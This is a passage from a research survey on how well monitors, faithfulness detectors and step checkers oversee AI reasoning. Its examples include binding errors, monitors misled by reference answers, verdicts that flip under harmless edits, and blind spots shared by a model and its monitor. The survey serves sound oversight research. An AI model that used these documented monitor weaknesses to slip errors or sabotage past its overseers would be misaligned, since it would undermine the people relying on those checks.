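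The mismatch was rarer on arithmetic, where the last step usually produces the answer. A model can also write down every binding correctly and then fail to combine them. One task in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* was to find the one entity that met two conditions. With entities that had not appeared in any multi-step training example, the model wrote the intermediate steps correctly 93% of the time but named the right entity only 1% of the time.

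### Right answer, wrong binding

The opposite error is harder to notice because people have little reason to examine a correct answer. Puduppully and colleagues could look for it because a program can check every step in their problems. They trained a model only on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid solution | Cases where a step used the wrong quantity |
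|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 197 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 377 |

Most of the other invalid solutions were too garbled for the program to parse. The 377 solutions in the last column looked normal, with correct arithmetic throughout. In one, the problem defined a quantity as 7 more than an owl's number of organs, but the model added 7 to the owl's number of cells. Both numbers were 0, so the final answer was still correct. A monitor that checked only the arithmetic would miss this binding error.

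Of the 377 answers, 234 were still correct because the wrong quantity had the same value or gave the same result, and 119 because a later step multiplied the error by zero. Zeros are unusually common in these problems, where numbers wrap around at 23, so 31.6% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary math. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they didn't measure faithfulness. The model may actually have used the number of cells, in which case the text accurately recorded a mistake that happened not to change the answer.

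Their checking program has a binding problem of its own. In one problem, an enclosure has two geckos with 6 bones each, seven crocodiles with 0 and one lizard with 8. The total is

$$2 \times 6 + 7 \times 0 + 1 \times 8 = 20$$

The model gave the crocodiles the lizard's bones and the lizard the crocodile's:

$$2 \times 6 + 7 \times 8 + 1 \times 0 = 68$$

This becomes 22 after wrapping around. The program accepted the solution because it checks which quantities a step uses and whether the arithmetic is right, but not which quantities the step multiplies together. At 20 operations, the program accepted the solutions behind 132 wrong answers, and 124 of them were of this kind.

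How often the written steps and the answer agree also depends on when training stops. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* tracked the gap between the share of correct answers and the share of responses in which both the answer and the steps were correct. The gap started near zero, grew to a peak, and then closed. It was larger and closed later on harder tasks. The paper attributes the gap to shortcuts that models find before they learn to follow the written procedure. Guessing and scoring rules may also explain some of it. A model that picks one of three candidates at random is right a third of the time, and the sorting task gave partial credit for answers but not for complete responses.

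### Four properties and two case studies

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that claims about written reasoning often run together four properties:

| Property | Question | Example with a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the overseer see the reasoning? | The log contains the agent's notes |
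| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation? | The agent used the account in its notes |
| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism that controls the behavior? | Swapping one tag changes the account |
| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the problem better than a simple baseline? | The monitor flags payments from the wrong account |

How much of the reasoning is visible varies, because some providers release only a summary. The summary may leave out hesitations and corrections, and the summarizer also has to track the bindings correctly.

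The first case study tested whether a monitor succeeds when it has all the relevant information. DeepSeek-14B analyzed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's verdict matched the human grade in 42% of 59 cases. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched it in 53%. Across three target models, the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

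One of those analyses concerned a program that measures a string of length $n$, reserves $2n+1$ bytes and copies the string twice. The measuring and copying functions all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit. But the target model wrote that a null character inside the string would make the measured length too short and cause an overflow. The jury accepted this claim, and two human reviewers rejected it.

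The gap between 42% and 53% is only about six cases, and the jury did somewhat better when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest. Still, the study shows convincingly that a monitor can misjudge an analysis even when it has the reference answer. The study has only weak evidence that the analyses were faithful. Removing a direction linked to finding vulnerabilities changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions.

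In the second study, the prompt included a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The researchers selected 11 cases in which DeepSeek-14B had switched to that answer and 11 in which it hadn't, and a GPT-5.4 monitor classified all 22 correctly. But the monitor was also given the correct answer, and a rule based only on the final answer would have done just as well. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the switch failed. Although 73% of the responses mentioned the expert, this didn't show that they described the expert's influence accurately, and no one verified that they did.

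### Is monitorability enough?

One reply is that an overseer needs monitorability but not faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this view of monitoring during use to Scott Emmons and colleagues. Their second case study supports it, because the monitor worked whether or not the reasoning was faithful.

A monitor that binds correctly can catch many binding errors even if the agent's written reasoning is made up. For example, it can catch a payment from the wrong account by comparing the payment with the instruction. The written reasoning can still provide a warning. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 434 of 697 wrong responses gave a number that couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. A monitor can check for this mismatch without knowing what the model computed internally.

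The reply fails when the monitor has to infer something it can't observe. A monitor that approves a payment in advance because the agent wrote "account 2" assumes the agent will follow its note. Faithfulness also matters when a wrong binding does no harm. If two invoices from the same supplier are for the same amount, an agent could confuse them without changing either payment. Until the agent handles invoices with different amounts, only its written reasoning could reveal the confusion, and only if that reasoning reflects the binding the agent used.

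An overseer can avoid part of this problem by checking the agent's actions instead of its notes. If the system holds each payment until a monitor has compared it with the instruction, the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's note to predict what the agent will do.

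## Do automated checkers of reasoning stay accurate on unfamiliar problems?

Having a monitor check each payment against the instruction before it goes through helps only if the monitor binds values to variables correctly, including in instructions unlike those used to validate it. Researchers have tested many automated checkers on new topics, new wording and the reasoning of new models. Most checkers lost some accuracy and a few lost a lot. But hardly any of the tests changed which value belongs to which variable, so they are only indirect evidence of how checkers handle problems that pair values and variables in new ways.

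### Faithfulness detectors

A faithfulness detector judges whether a model's reasoning trace, the written reasoning for an answer, reflects the computation behind that answer. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six such detectors with a protocol they call FaithShift. They produced 14,996 traces from 750 questions on math, common sense and other reasoning. The traces differed in ten ways, including wording, order of steps, language, subject and the model that wrote them.

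The first four number columns of the table give AUROC. "Changed verdicts" is how often a detector changed a verdict that should have stayed the same. The last column is the share of those changes that also appeared when the researchers retrained the detector, changing only the random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training data.

| What the detector uses | Familiar cases | New subject | New model | New language | Changed verdicts | Share due to seeds |
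|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted cues | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31% | 30% |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 28% | 30% |
| Hidden states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25% | 30% |
| Behavior and internal features | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 27% | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 28% | 82% |
| SIFT, the proposed detector | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10% | 27% |

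Mohammad and colleagues emphasize that all five existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC, but for most of them that loss came on the hardest change, between English and Turkish. When the subject changed, three detectors lost only 0.05 to 0.09. The other two, which rely on cue mentions and on responses to edits, lost 0.19 and 0.24, although they had scored highest on familiar cases.

The paper also concludes that random seeds cause over 80% of the instability and that changes in the problem are a minor cause. Its figures support this for only one detector. For the other five, about 70% of the changed verdicts remain after subtracting the effect of seeds. The seed share is exactly 30% for four detectors, which is surprising for separate measurements. Averaging several retrained copies of a detector is still an easy precaution, but it wouldn't remove most of the instability in the table.

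SIFT changed its verdict least often, partly because it abstains when a trace looks too different from its training data, as it did on 51% of traces. When it judged only the 45% of traces it was most confident about, 20% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 32% when it judged every trace. The paper reports a combined stability and sensitivity score of 0.72 for SIFT, just above the 0.71 for a group of ordinary detectors. But the formula multiplies by the share of traces judged, which was 49% for SIFT, so its score can't exceed 0.49 and the comparison is hard to trust.

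A theorem in the same paper explains why a high AUROC doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. Let $m$ be the distance between a detector's score and its alarm threshold, and suppose that a harmless change, such as rewording, moves the score by $\gamma\Delta$, up or down with equal probability. The share of verdicts that flip is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[\,|m| \le \gamma|\Delta|\,\big]$$

If the scores' distances from the threshold follow a bell curve and rewording moves each score by half a standard deviation, about 19% of verdicts flip. AUROC gives little information about how many cases lie that close to the threshold.

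This evidence comes from a single preprint with some inconsistent figures, so a second study is valuable. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that translates activations at each layer into words the model is likely to produce, then tracks how these words change as the reasoning proceeds. The researchers trained it on one of four kinds of question (algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine) and tested it on the others without retraining. It kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces).

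That result is weaker than it sounds, because guessing already scores 0.5. On familiar questions the detector averaged about 0.72 with one of the two models, so its score would fall to about 0.64 and it would keep roughly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The hidden-state detector in Mohammad and colleagues' study also kept 89% of its score on a new subject. The two studies therefore agree fairly well about new subjects, although one describes a collapse and the other successful generalization.

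Algebra may be an exception. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports good transfer between several of the other subjects, but most transfers to or from algebra word problems kept less than half of the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. This is worrying for binding because algebra problems require a solver to track many quantities, but they also differ from the other questions in many other ways that could explain the drop.

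Part of the difficulty is that researchers don't agree on which traces are faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and they labeled 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the cases faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that, for one kind of hint, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

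*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a detector's overall score depends largely on how often the target model is right, and that detectors based on standard metrics fail when the model's answer is wrong. Models make more mistakes on many recombined problems, so a detector could score worse there even if its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers both stayed the same.

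### Monitors for the reasoning of new models

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. The researchers trained a small monitor with 4 billion parameters on 8,796 reasoning traces. The monitor's prompt describes what to look for, such as flattery or a privacy leak, so the same monitor can do many tasks. They then tested it on reasoning from two models that had produced none of its training data, without changing the alarm threshold.

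The score in the table is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 25.

| What the monitor looks for | Standard test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a given skill | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Following instructions | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |

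The monitor transferred well on two of these tasks. On instruction following, where it was already weak, it did worse than chance on GLM's reasoning. The questions differ between the columns, so the higher scores for Kimi don't show that the monitor works better on new models. Shortening the reasoning lowered the average score over all 11 tasks from 69.6 to 65.5, and disguising the relevant cues lowered it to 63.5.

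Yan and colleagues also kept the trace fixed and changed only the description of what the monitor should look for. The monitor gave the right description a higher score than a wrong one in 94–100% of pairs, so its scores evidently depend on the description. On sabotage, however, the right descriptions averaged 1.00 and the wrong ones 0.83, and both would exceed many alarm thresholds.

A monitor with narrower training may ignore its prompt. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then asked them whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. The cyberattack training produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on the agent task itself. Training on movie reviews or chemical weapons helped less.

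However, when asked "Is the user French?" about conversations on cyberattacks, the trained monitor kept answering yes for harmful ones. It had answered correctly before training. The original model found both the conversations and the question easy, so the monitor failed on a new combination of familiar parts, although the combination was of a text with a question, not of parts within the text. Later training on general instructions largely fixed the problem.

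The target model can also become harder to monitor while the monitor stays the same. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reinforcement learning on science questions made Qwen3-4B's reasoning slightly less monitorable on science and much less so on code.

### Does knowing the right answer help?

Evaluators often give a monitor the correct answer, which makes the task look easier than it will be in use. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured the difference with 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and language models helped to find the first false step, if any, in each solution. Of the solutions, 130 were entirely correct, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

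Eight monitors judged every solution with and without the correct answer. Knowing it raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but the improvement depended on the kind of error:

- If the final answer was wrong, monitors flagged the solution 30 percentage points more often.
- If the final answer was right but a step was false, they flagged it 8 points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 20 points less to 3 points more.

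The second result comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. Still, the interval makes a large improvement unlikely.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors wrong answers labeled as correct. When the labeled answer matched a solution's wrong answer, monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. When the labeled answer contradicted an entirely correct solution, they flagged that solution 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, the monitor claimed to have found the error in an intermediate step. The monitors apparently compared the final answers and, if these differed, then found fault with the reasoning.

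In the jury study of code analyses, reference answers did not stop jurors from accepting wrong analyses either. Known answers can also affect a step checker's training data. *ScalePRM* found that a model that saw the right answer while labeling steps tended to accept flawed steps that led to it. A process reward model trained on those labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in math solutions, while one trained on majority votes among 16 independent checks made without the answer scored 67.5. The difference is small, but it shows that a step checker doesn't need known answers to train well.

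For binding errors, the 24 solutions are the most relevant, since confusing two equal quantities can also leave the final answer right.

### Step checkers on harder and different problems

Process reward models transfer poorly when their training differs greatly from the test. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained one on artificial symbolic problems and tested it on ProcessBench, scored by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. F1 rose from 4.1 without this training to 19.2 after 20,000 examples. *ScalePRM*'s math-trained checker scored far higher, at 67.5, although the two checkers started from different base models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists better generalization across domains as one of the field's main challenges.

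Checkers do better when they go from easy to hard problems in the same subject. This is useful because people can label solutions to easy problems, train a reward model on those labels, and apply it to problems too hard for them to judge (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024). In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), checkers trained only on grade-school math helped choose among solutions to competition and college problems. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning generalized better than those that gave only a score.

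But choosing the best of 32 solutions is easier than finding an error, because the checker only has to rank a correct solution above the others. It may do so by recognizing a typical answer or a careful style. An overseer with only one solution needs to know whether it contains a mistake.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested checkers on frontier models' solutions to hard, recent competition problems and found that weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that the older ProcessBench problems have been public for years, so checkers may have memorized their solutions. The solutions in Hard2Verify are also much longer. Memorization, length and difficulty could each explain part of the gap in checkers' accuracy between the two tests.

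Changes unrelated to the problem also affect checkers' accuracy. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the untuned model QwQ-32B scored 65.4 on olympiad problems when prompted to find the first bad step, but 40.1 when prompted to judge every step. In *EST-PRM* (2026), Shihab, Afrin and colleagues edited 4,687 reasoning chains without changing whether the steps were correct. Under one kind of edit, the most affected of five process reward models gave inflated scores 47.6% of the time.

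A step checker may also flag the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a plausible step may look suspicious only when its consequences appear later. This is likely with binding errors, such as writing "Account 1 holds $500" when the $500 is in account 2. That step looks fine by itself, and the first step that looks wrong may be a negative balance several lines later. In the symbolic problems of *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision*, Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of solutions.

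### Which tests changed the bindings?

None of these transfer tests changed the binding structure while keeping the topic and wording the same. Wang and colleagues changed the subject, and Yan and colleagues changed the model that wrote the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues changed the answer shown to the monitor. The tests of step checkers changed the subject, difficulty or format. Harder problems probably had more bindings, but nobody separated the effect of additional bindings from the effects of other differences.

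The closest case is FaithShift's reordering of steps, which changed the verdicts of the five existing detectors in only 6–9% of cases and SIFT's in almost none. But a harmless reordering keeps every value assigned to the same variable, so a detector could pass this test without tracking bindings.

A suitable method already exists for testing models that solve problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generate math problems from a graph that records which quantities depend on which. They can enlarge the graph or move the story from a zoo to a school, changing one while keeping the other fixed. A program then turns each solution into a graph and compares every quantity, its dependencies and its value with the original. This comparison would catch the swapped gecko-enclosure numbers that Puduppully and colleagues'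 program accepted, because the total would be wrong.

Evaluators would also need to record binding errors separately. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) does so for models that look for security flaws in code. Its eight error types include applying a change to the wrong variable and failing to notice that two names refer to the same thing. A checker's overall accuracy could stay high even if it missed most errors of these two types.

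### What symbolic checkers guarantee

A symbolic checker follows fixed rules, so unfamiliar combinations don't affect it. Once a program contains `account_b = 2`, every later use of `account_b` gives 2 until another line changes it, however many variables the program has. Fodor and Pylyshyn had this kind of system in mind.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, gives a similar guarantee for arguments because it is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. The checker in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) rejects any step that uses a formula other than a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result still in scope. In ordinary writing, a reader might easily miss that an argument relies on an assumption it has already dropped.

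Symbolic comparison can also catch a familiar item in the wrong place. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) gives an example in which a record has two sets of states. An explanation of the record puts "RegCheck", which appears only in the first set, in the second set instead of "TransactionLog". A second model turns the explanation back into a record, and a program compares it with the original fact by fact. Seven of the eight facts match, and the program rejects the explanation because of the one mismatch.

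In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning as an executable graph. Each operation lists its inputs, and a program runs the graph to get the answer. The answer therefore comes from the written bindings, which isn't guaranteed when a model writes its reasoning in the ordinary way.

The graph itself can still be wrong. After training, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer to 44%, 66% and 30% of the problems in three arithmetic sets. The same model got 85% of the third set right with ordinary reinforcement learning and free-form reasoning, though it may have seen many of those problems before.

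One of the training rewards also doesn't account for bindings. It counts how many values in the model's graph appear in the correct graph, regardless of what they belong to. If Ann has 5 apples and Bob has 3, a graph that swaps the two numbers has the same values and total, so it gets full credit on a question about the total.

### How translation brings the problem back

Most instructions and arguments are in ordinary language, and something has to translate them before a symbolic checker can work. That is usually a language model, which must bind correctly to translate correctly. Suppose it turns "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" into

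$$\mathrm{Loves}(\text{Pete}, \text{pie}) \land \mathrm{Loves}(\text{Ann}, \text{jam})$$

This is a valid formula, and a proof assistant will correctly confirm that "Ann loves jam" follows from it. Researchers know this type of mistake well. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists swapped arguments and wrong entities among common translation errors. A checklist in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) adds attaching one entity's property to another and using one variable for two entities.

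Translation errors of all kinds are fairly common. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 translations that Lean could process but evaluators had rejected as unfaithful, and confirmed errors in 132. Some were obvious errors that made the translated statement trivially true.

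For oversight, the most worrying translation errors are those that correct a mistake in the original reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean couldn't process a faithful translation. Although the system had been instructed to preserve such errors, it revised the translation until Lean could process it, which removed the student's error.

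The same can happen to a whole proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra turned a wrong proof into a correct one that Lean accepted. The paper points out that a correct formal proof establishes the theorem but not that the original argument was right. Such a proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model's reasoning was sound.

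Checking the translation helps only partly. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating the formula back into ordinary language can hide the original error. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) tests whether the translated statements contradict each other, but this test would miss swapped facts about Pete and Ann, because they are consistent. *SAFE* (2026) makes a model write each step as two entities and the relation between them, so that a checker, also a language model, can compare that relation with the source text.

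For some tasks, an overseer can avoid translation. If the person requesting a payment fills in a form with separate fields for the invoice and the account, a simple program can compare the form with the agent's payment, and no model has to work out which account belongs to which invoice.

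## When does a test on familiar problems justify trust on recombined ones?

Most instructions don't come as forms with a separate field for each account, so a company has to judge from past results whether its monitor will handle new ones. Suppose the monitor caught every wrong payment in a long test on familiar instructions. To expect the same on recombined instructions, the company has to assume four things:

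1. The target model binds in the same way on the new problems.
2. What the monitor reads carries the binding that produces the answer.
3. The monitor also binds correctly on the new problems.
4. The validation set varied everything that could make the other assumptions false.

A probe or a chain-of-thought monitor depends on all four assumptions, while a monitor that compares a finished payment with the instruction depends only on those about its own binding and the validation set.

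### Does the target model bind in the same way?

Even a monitor that checks finished payments will let more wrong ones through if the agent makes more errors. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of wrong payments whether the instructions are familiar or recombined, and the agent errs on 2% of familiar instructions but 10% of recombined ones. Wrong payments then get through in 0.1% of familiar cases and 0.5% of recombined ones.

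A probe also works only if the model still stores the binding in the same place and form. Correct answers are weak evidence of that, since a model can keep a shortcut alongside a general procedure. A more direct test is to look for the familiar mechanism in each new problem. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located the part of the residual stream that carries a variable in problems the model solves. For a new problem, they copied the activations from that part into the model's runs on several familiar problems and checked whether the answers changed as they should. If they don't, the model probably isn't using its usual procedure, and its answer to the new problem is suspect.

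In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. When the researchers changed the currency sign, an ordinary probe's AUROC for predicting whether the model was right fell from 0.96 to 0.63, while the copying method's fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Someone choosing between the two by their scores on familiar problems would have picked the probe, which did worse after the change. The copying method was the best in eight of ten such tests.

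This is good evidence that a detector lasts longer if it relies on the mechanism the model uses. But the changes involved wording, language, typing errors and the like, and did not alter which value belonged to which variable. The method also requires researchers to know the mechanism, which they do for only a few tasks.

### Does the monitor read the binding that matters?

An overseer can test this assumption by editing the account in the agent's notes, or swapping the tags in its activations, and checking whether the payment changes to match. These interventions have to work on recombined problems too, because the agent can represent a binding differently in different contexts.

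In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, for example, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to combine two inputs into an intermediate value, then combine that value with a third input to get the answer. The models learned to give similar internal vectors to all pairs of inputs with the same intermediate value. In a variant where the second input also affected the answer directly, the models learned a separate representation of the intermediate value for each second input. Even after very long training had brought accuracy to 96%, the vectors did not group by the intermediate value alone. Training the models to write that value down helped but did not remove the problem.

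A payment task would have the same structure if the supplier determined both the account and the spending limit. A probe trained to read the account for some suppliers might then misread it for others, even if the agent paid correctly. A validation set for probes should therefore include variables that affect the answer in two ways.

### How much can a test of the monitor cover?

The monitor's own binding is easier to test, because an overseer can keep the payment fixed and swap two accounts in the instruction. The verdict should reverse. But nobody can try every list. Suppose each list gives eight people eight different tasks, and there are 47 possible people and 25 possible tasks. The number of sets of pairs is

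$$\binom{47}{8} \times \frac{25!}{17!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

At a million lists per second, testing them all would take about 430,000 years.

However, there are only 47 × 25 = 1,175 pairs. Since each list holds eight, 147 lists can include every pair, and 1,176 can put every pair in every position. Those 1,176 lists would be enough only if the monitor's errors depended on the pair and its position but not on the rest of the list, such as whether two tasks were alike. That assumption needs its own test.

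Statistics adds a second limit. If the monitor catches all of 300 wrong payments, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1\%$$

The 300 trials have to be wrong payments, because the monitor can only miss an error when the agent makes one. If the agent gets 2% of instructions wrong, collecting 300 wrong payments takes about 15,000 runs.

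The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the trials. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of errors on familiar instructions and 50% on recombined ones, and a tenth of the errors in use come from recombined instructions. Its overall miss rate is then

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.9\%$$

Three hundred familiar errors, or three million, would give no warning of this.

A monitor that does well on problems with few bindings can also fail often on problems with many. If it gets each binding right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of 50 bindings right only $0.99^{50} = 60.5\%$ of the time. To get all 50 right 99% of the time, it would need about 99.98% accuracy on each.

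### What can theory guarantee?

Since no test can cover every combination, a guarantee has to come from assumptions about how the new problems relate to the old. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the standard result. For any classifier $h$ from a class $H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

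Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are its error rates on the familiar problems $D_S$ and the new ones $D_T$, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on both. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on the familiar problems and at some rate on the new ones. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs.

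For example, the monitor that pairs invoices with accounts by order has $\varepsilon_S = 0$ on lists in matching order. A monitor that really binds invoices to accounts is right on both matching and reversed lists, so if the class includes it, $\lambda = 0$. The two monitors always agree on matching lists and always disagree on reversed ones. The divergence is therefore 2, and the bound on the error for reversed lists is 100%, which any monitor satisfies.

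If $H$ is not too complex, an overseer can estimate the divergence from unlabeled examples by training a classifier to tell familiar problems from new ones. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers to the new problems, so the overseer has to assume it is small.

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, get a much stronger result from much stronger assumptions. They prove that certain simple transformers make no errors at all on new combinations of tokens, or on longer sequences, if four conditions hold:

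- The correct rule is one that the network can represent exactly.
- The network has limited capacity. In the simplest version, a single layer turns the output of attention into the answer, and attention has no softmax.
- Training includes every combination of two tokens at every two positions, though not every whole sequence.
- Training data is unlimited, and the network fits it perfectly.

The condition on pairs of tokens resembles the plan to test 1,176 lists instead of $10^{19}$, and the limit on capacity makes such a plan sufficient. Without that limit, a network could output the correct $f(x)$ throughout the training range and $f(x) + c$ elsewhere, and its training error would still be zero. Ahuja and Mansouri note that this argument proves such a network exists, but not that training would find it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*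 (2025) interprets their assumptions as ways to match the network's structure to the task and to keep its representations unambiguous and minimal.

No current language model meets these conditions. The basic theorem also doesn't account for word order. The version that includes token positions assumes that tokens far enough apart don't affect each other, but an instruction can name an account many pages before the payment.

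Chang and colleagues instead ask how far a learner can get by pattern matching alone. Suppose two fragments of input gave the same answer in at least $k$ shared contexts and never gave different answers. The learner may then swap one for the other. A new problem is covered if a chain of such swaps leads from it to a training example. For the two-step task with $n$ possible tokens, covering all new combinations of familiar steps takes roughly

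$$N \approx n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

training examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. With $k = 2$ the exponent is 2.25, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by almost five. In experiments the exponent was 2.26, and it stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Outside the covered region, accuracy remained at chance however long training lasted.

The researchers used random functions so that the models could learn only from such swaps. Real tasks give models more to learn from, and a model that reuses one general operation, like the addition procedure Exoo and colleagues found, can go beyond its coverage. Coverage therefore shows where a monitor needs more than pattern matching, but not whether the monitor can do more than match patterns.

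### When the model and the monitor fail together

A monitor's miss rate also depends on whose errors it has to catch. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of cases. If its monitor misses 5% of errors regardless of their kind, errors go undetected in 0.1% of cases, or 100 of every 100,000 payments. If the monitor instead misses 60% of the errors this agent makes, they go undetected in 1.2% of cases, or 1,200 of every 100,000 payments.

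A test with randomly planted errors could easily report the 5%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore says that misses must be measured on the generating model's own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides evidence that this matters. Six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

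Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their separate rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would share an error on 0.5% of false claims, and the most they could share is 5%. With a correlation of 0.28, the average for one type of probe in the study, the figure is 2.3%.

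Running the monitor again may not help, because it may miss the same errors each time. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that its verifier seldom missed critical errors in proofs, and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. That is true if misses are random. A monitor that misses 60% of errors at random in each run misses only 22% after three runs. But if half of the errors lie in a blind spot where the monitor never catches anything, and it misses a random 20% of the rest each time, it also misses 60% in one run but still misses just over 50% after three. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves more generally that adding critics with the same blind spot can't reduce errors below the share that falls inside it.

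### Can oversight do without systematic binding?

One could object that none of this requires a model or monitor that binds variables systematically. It might be enough for the model and monitor to make different errors, for the monitor to abstain on unfamiliar problems, or for something outside both to check the result.

Models that make different errors would help a great deal, but they are hard to find. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the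 questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Choosing a monitor from another model family is a sensible precaution with a small effect. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of probe they rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, which changing families doesn't improve. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) adds that even an unrelated monitor catches fewer errors from a stronger model, because those errors are subtler.

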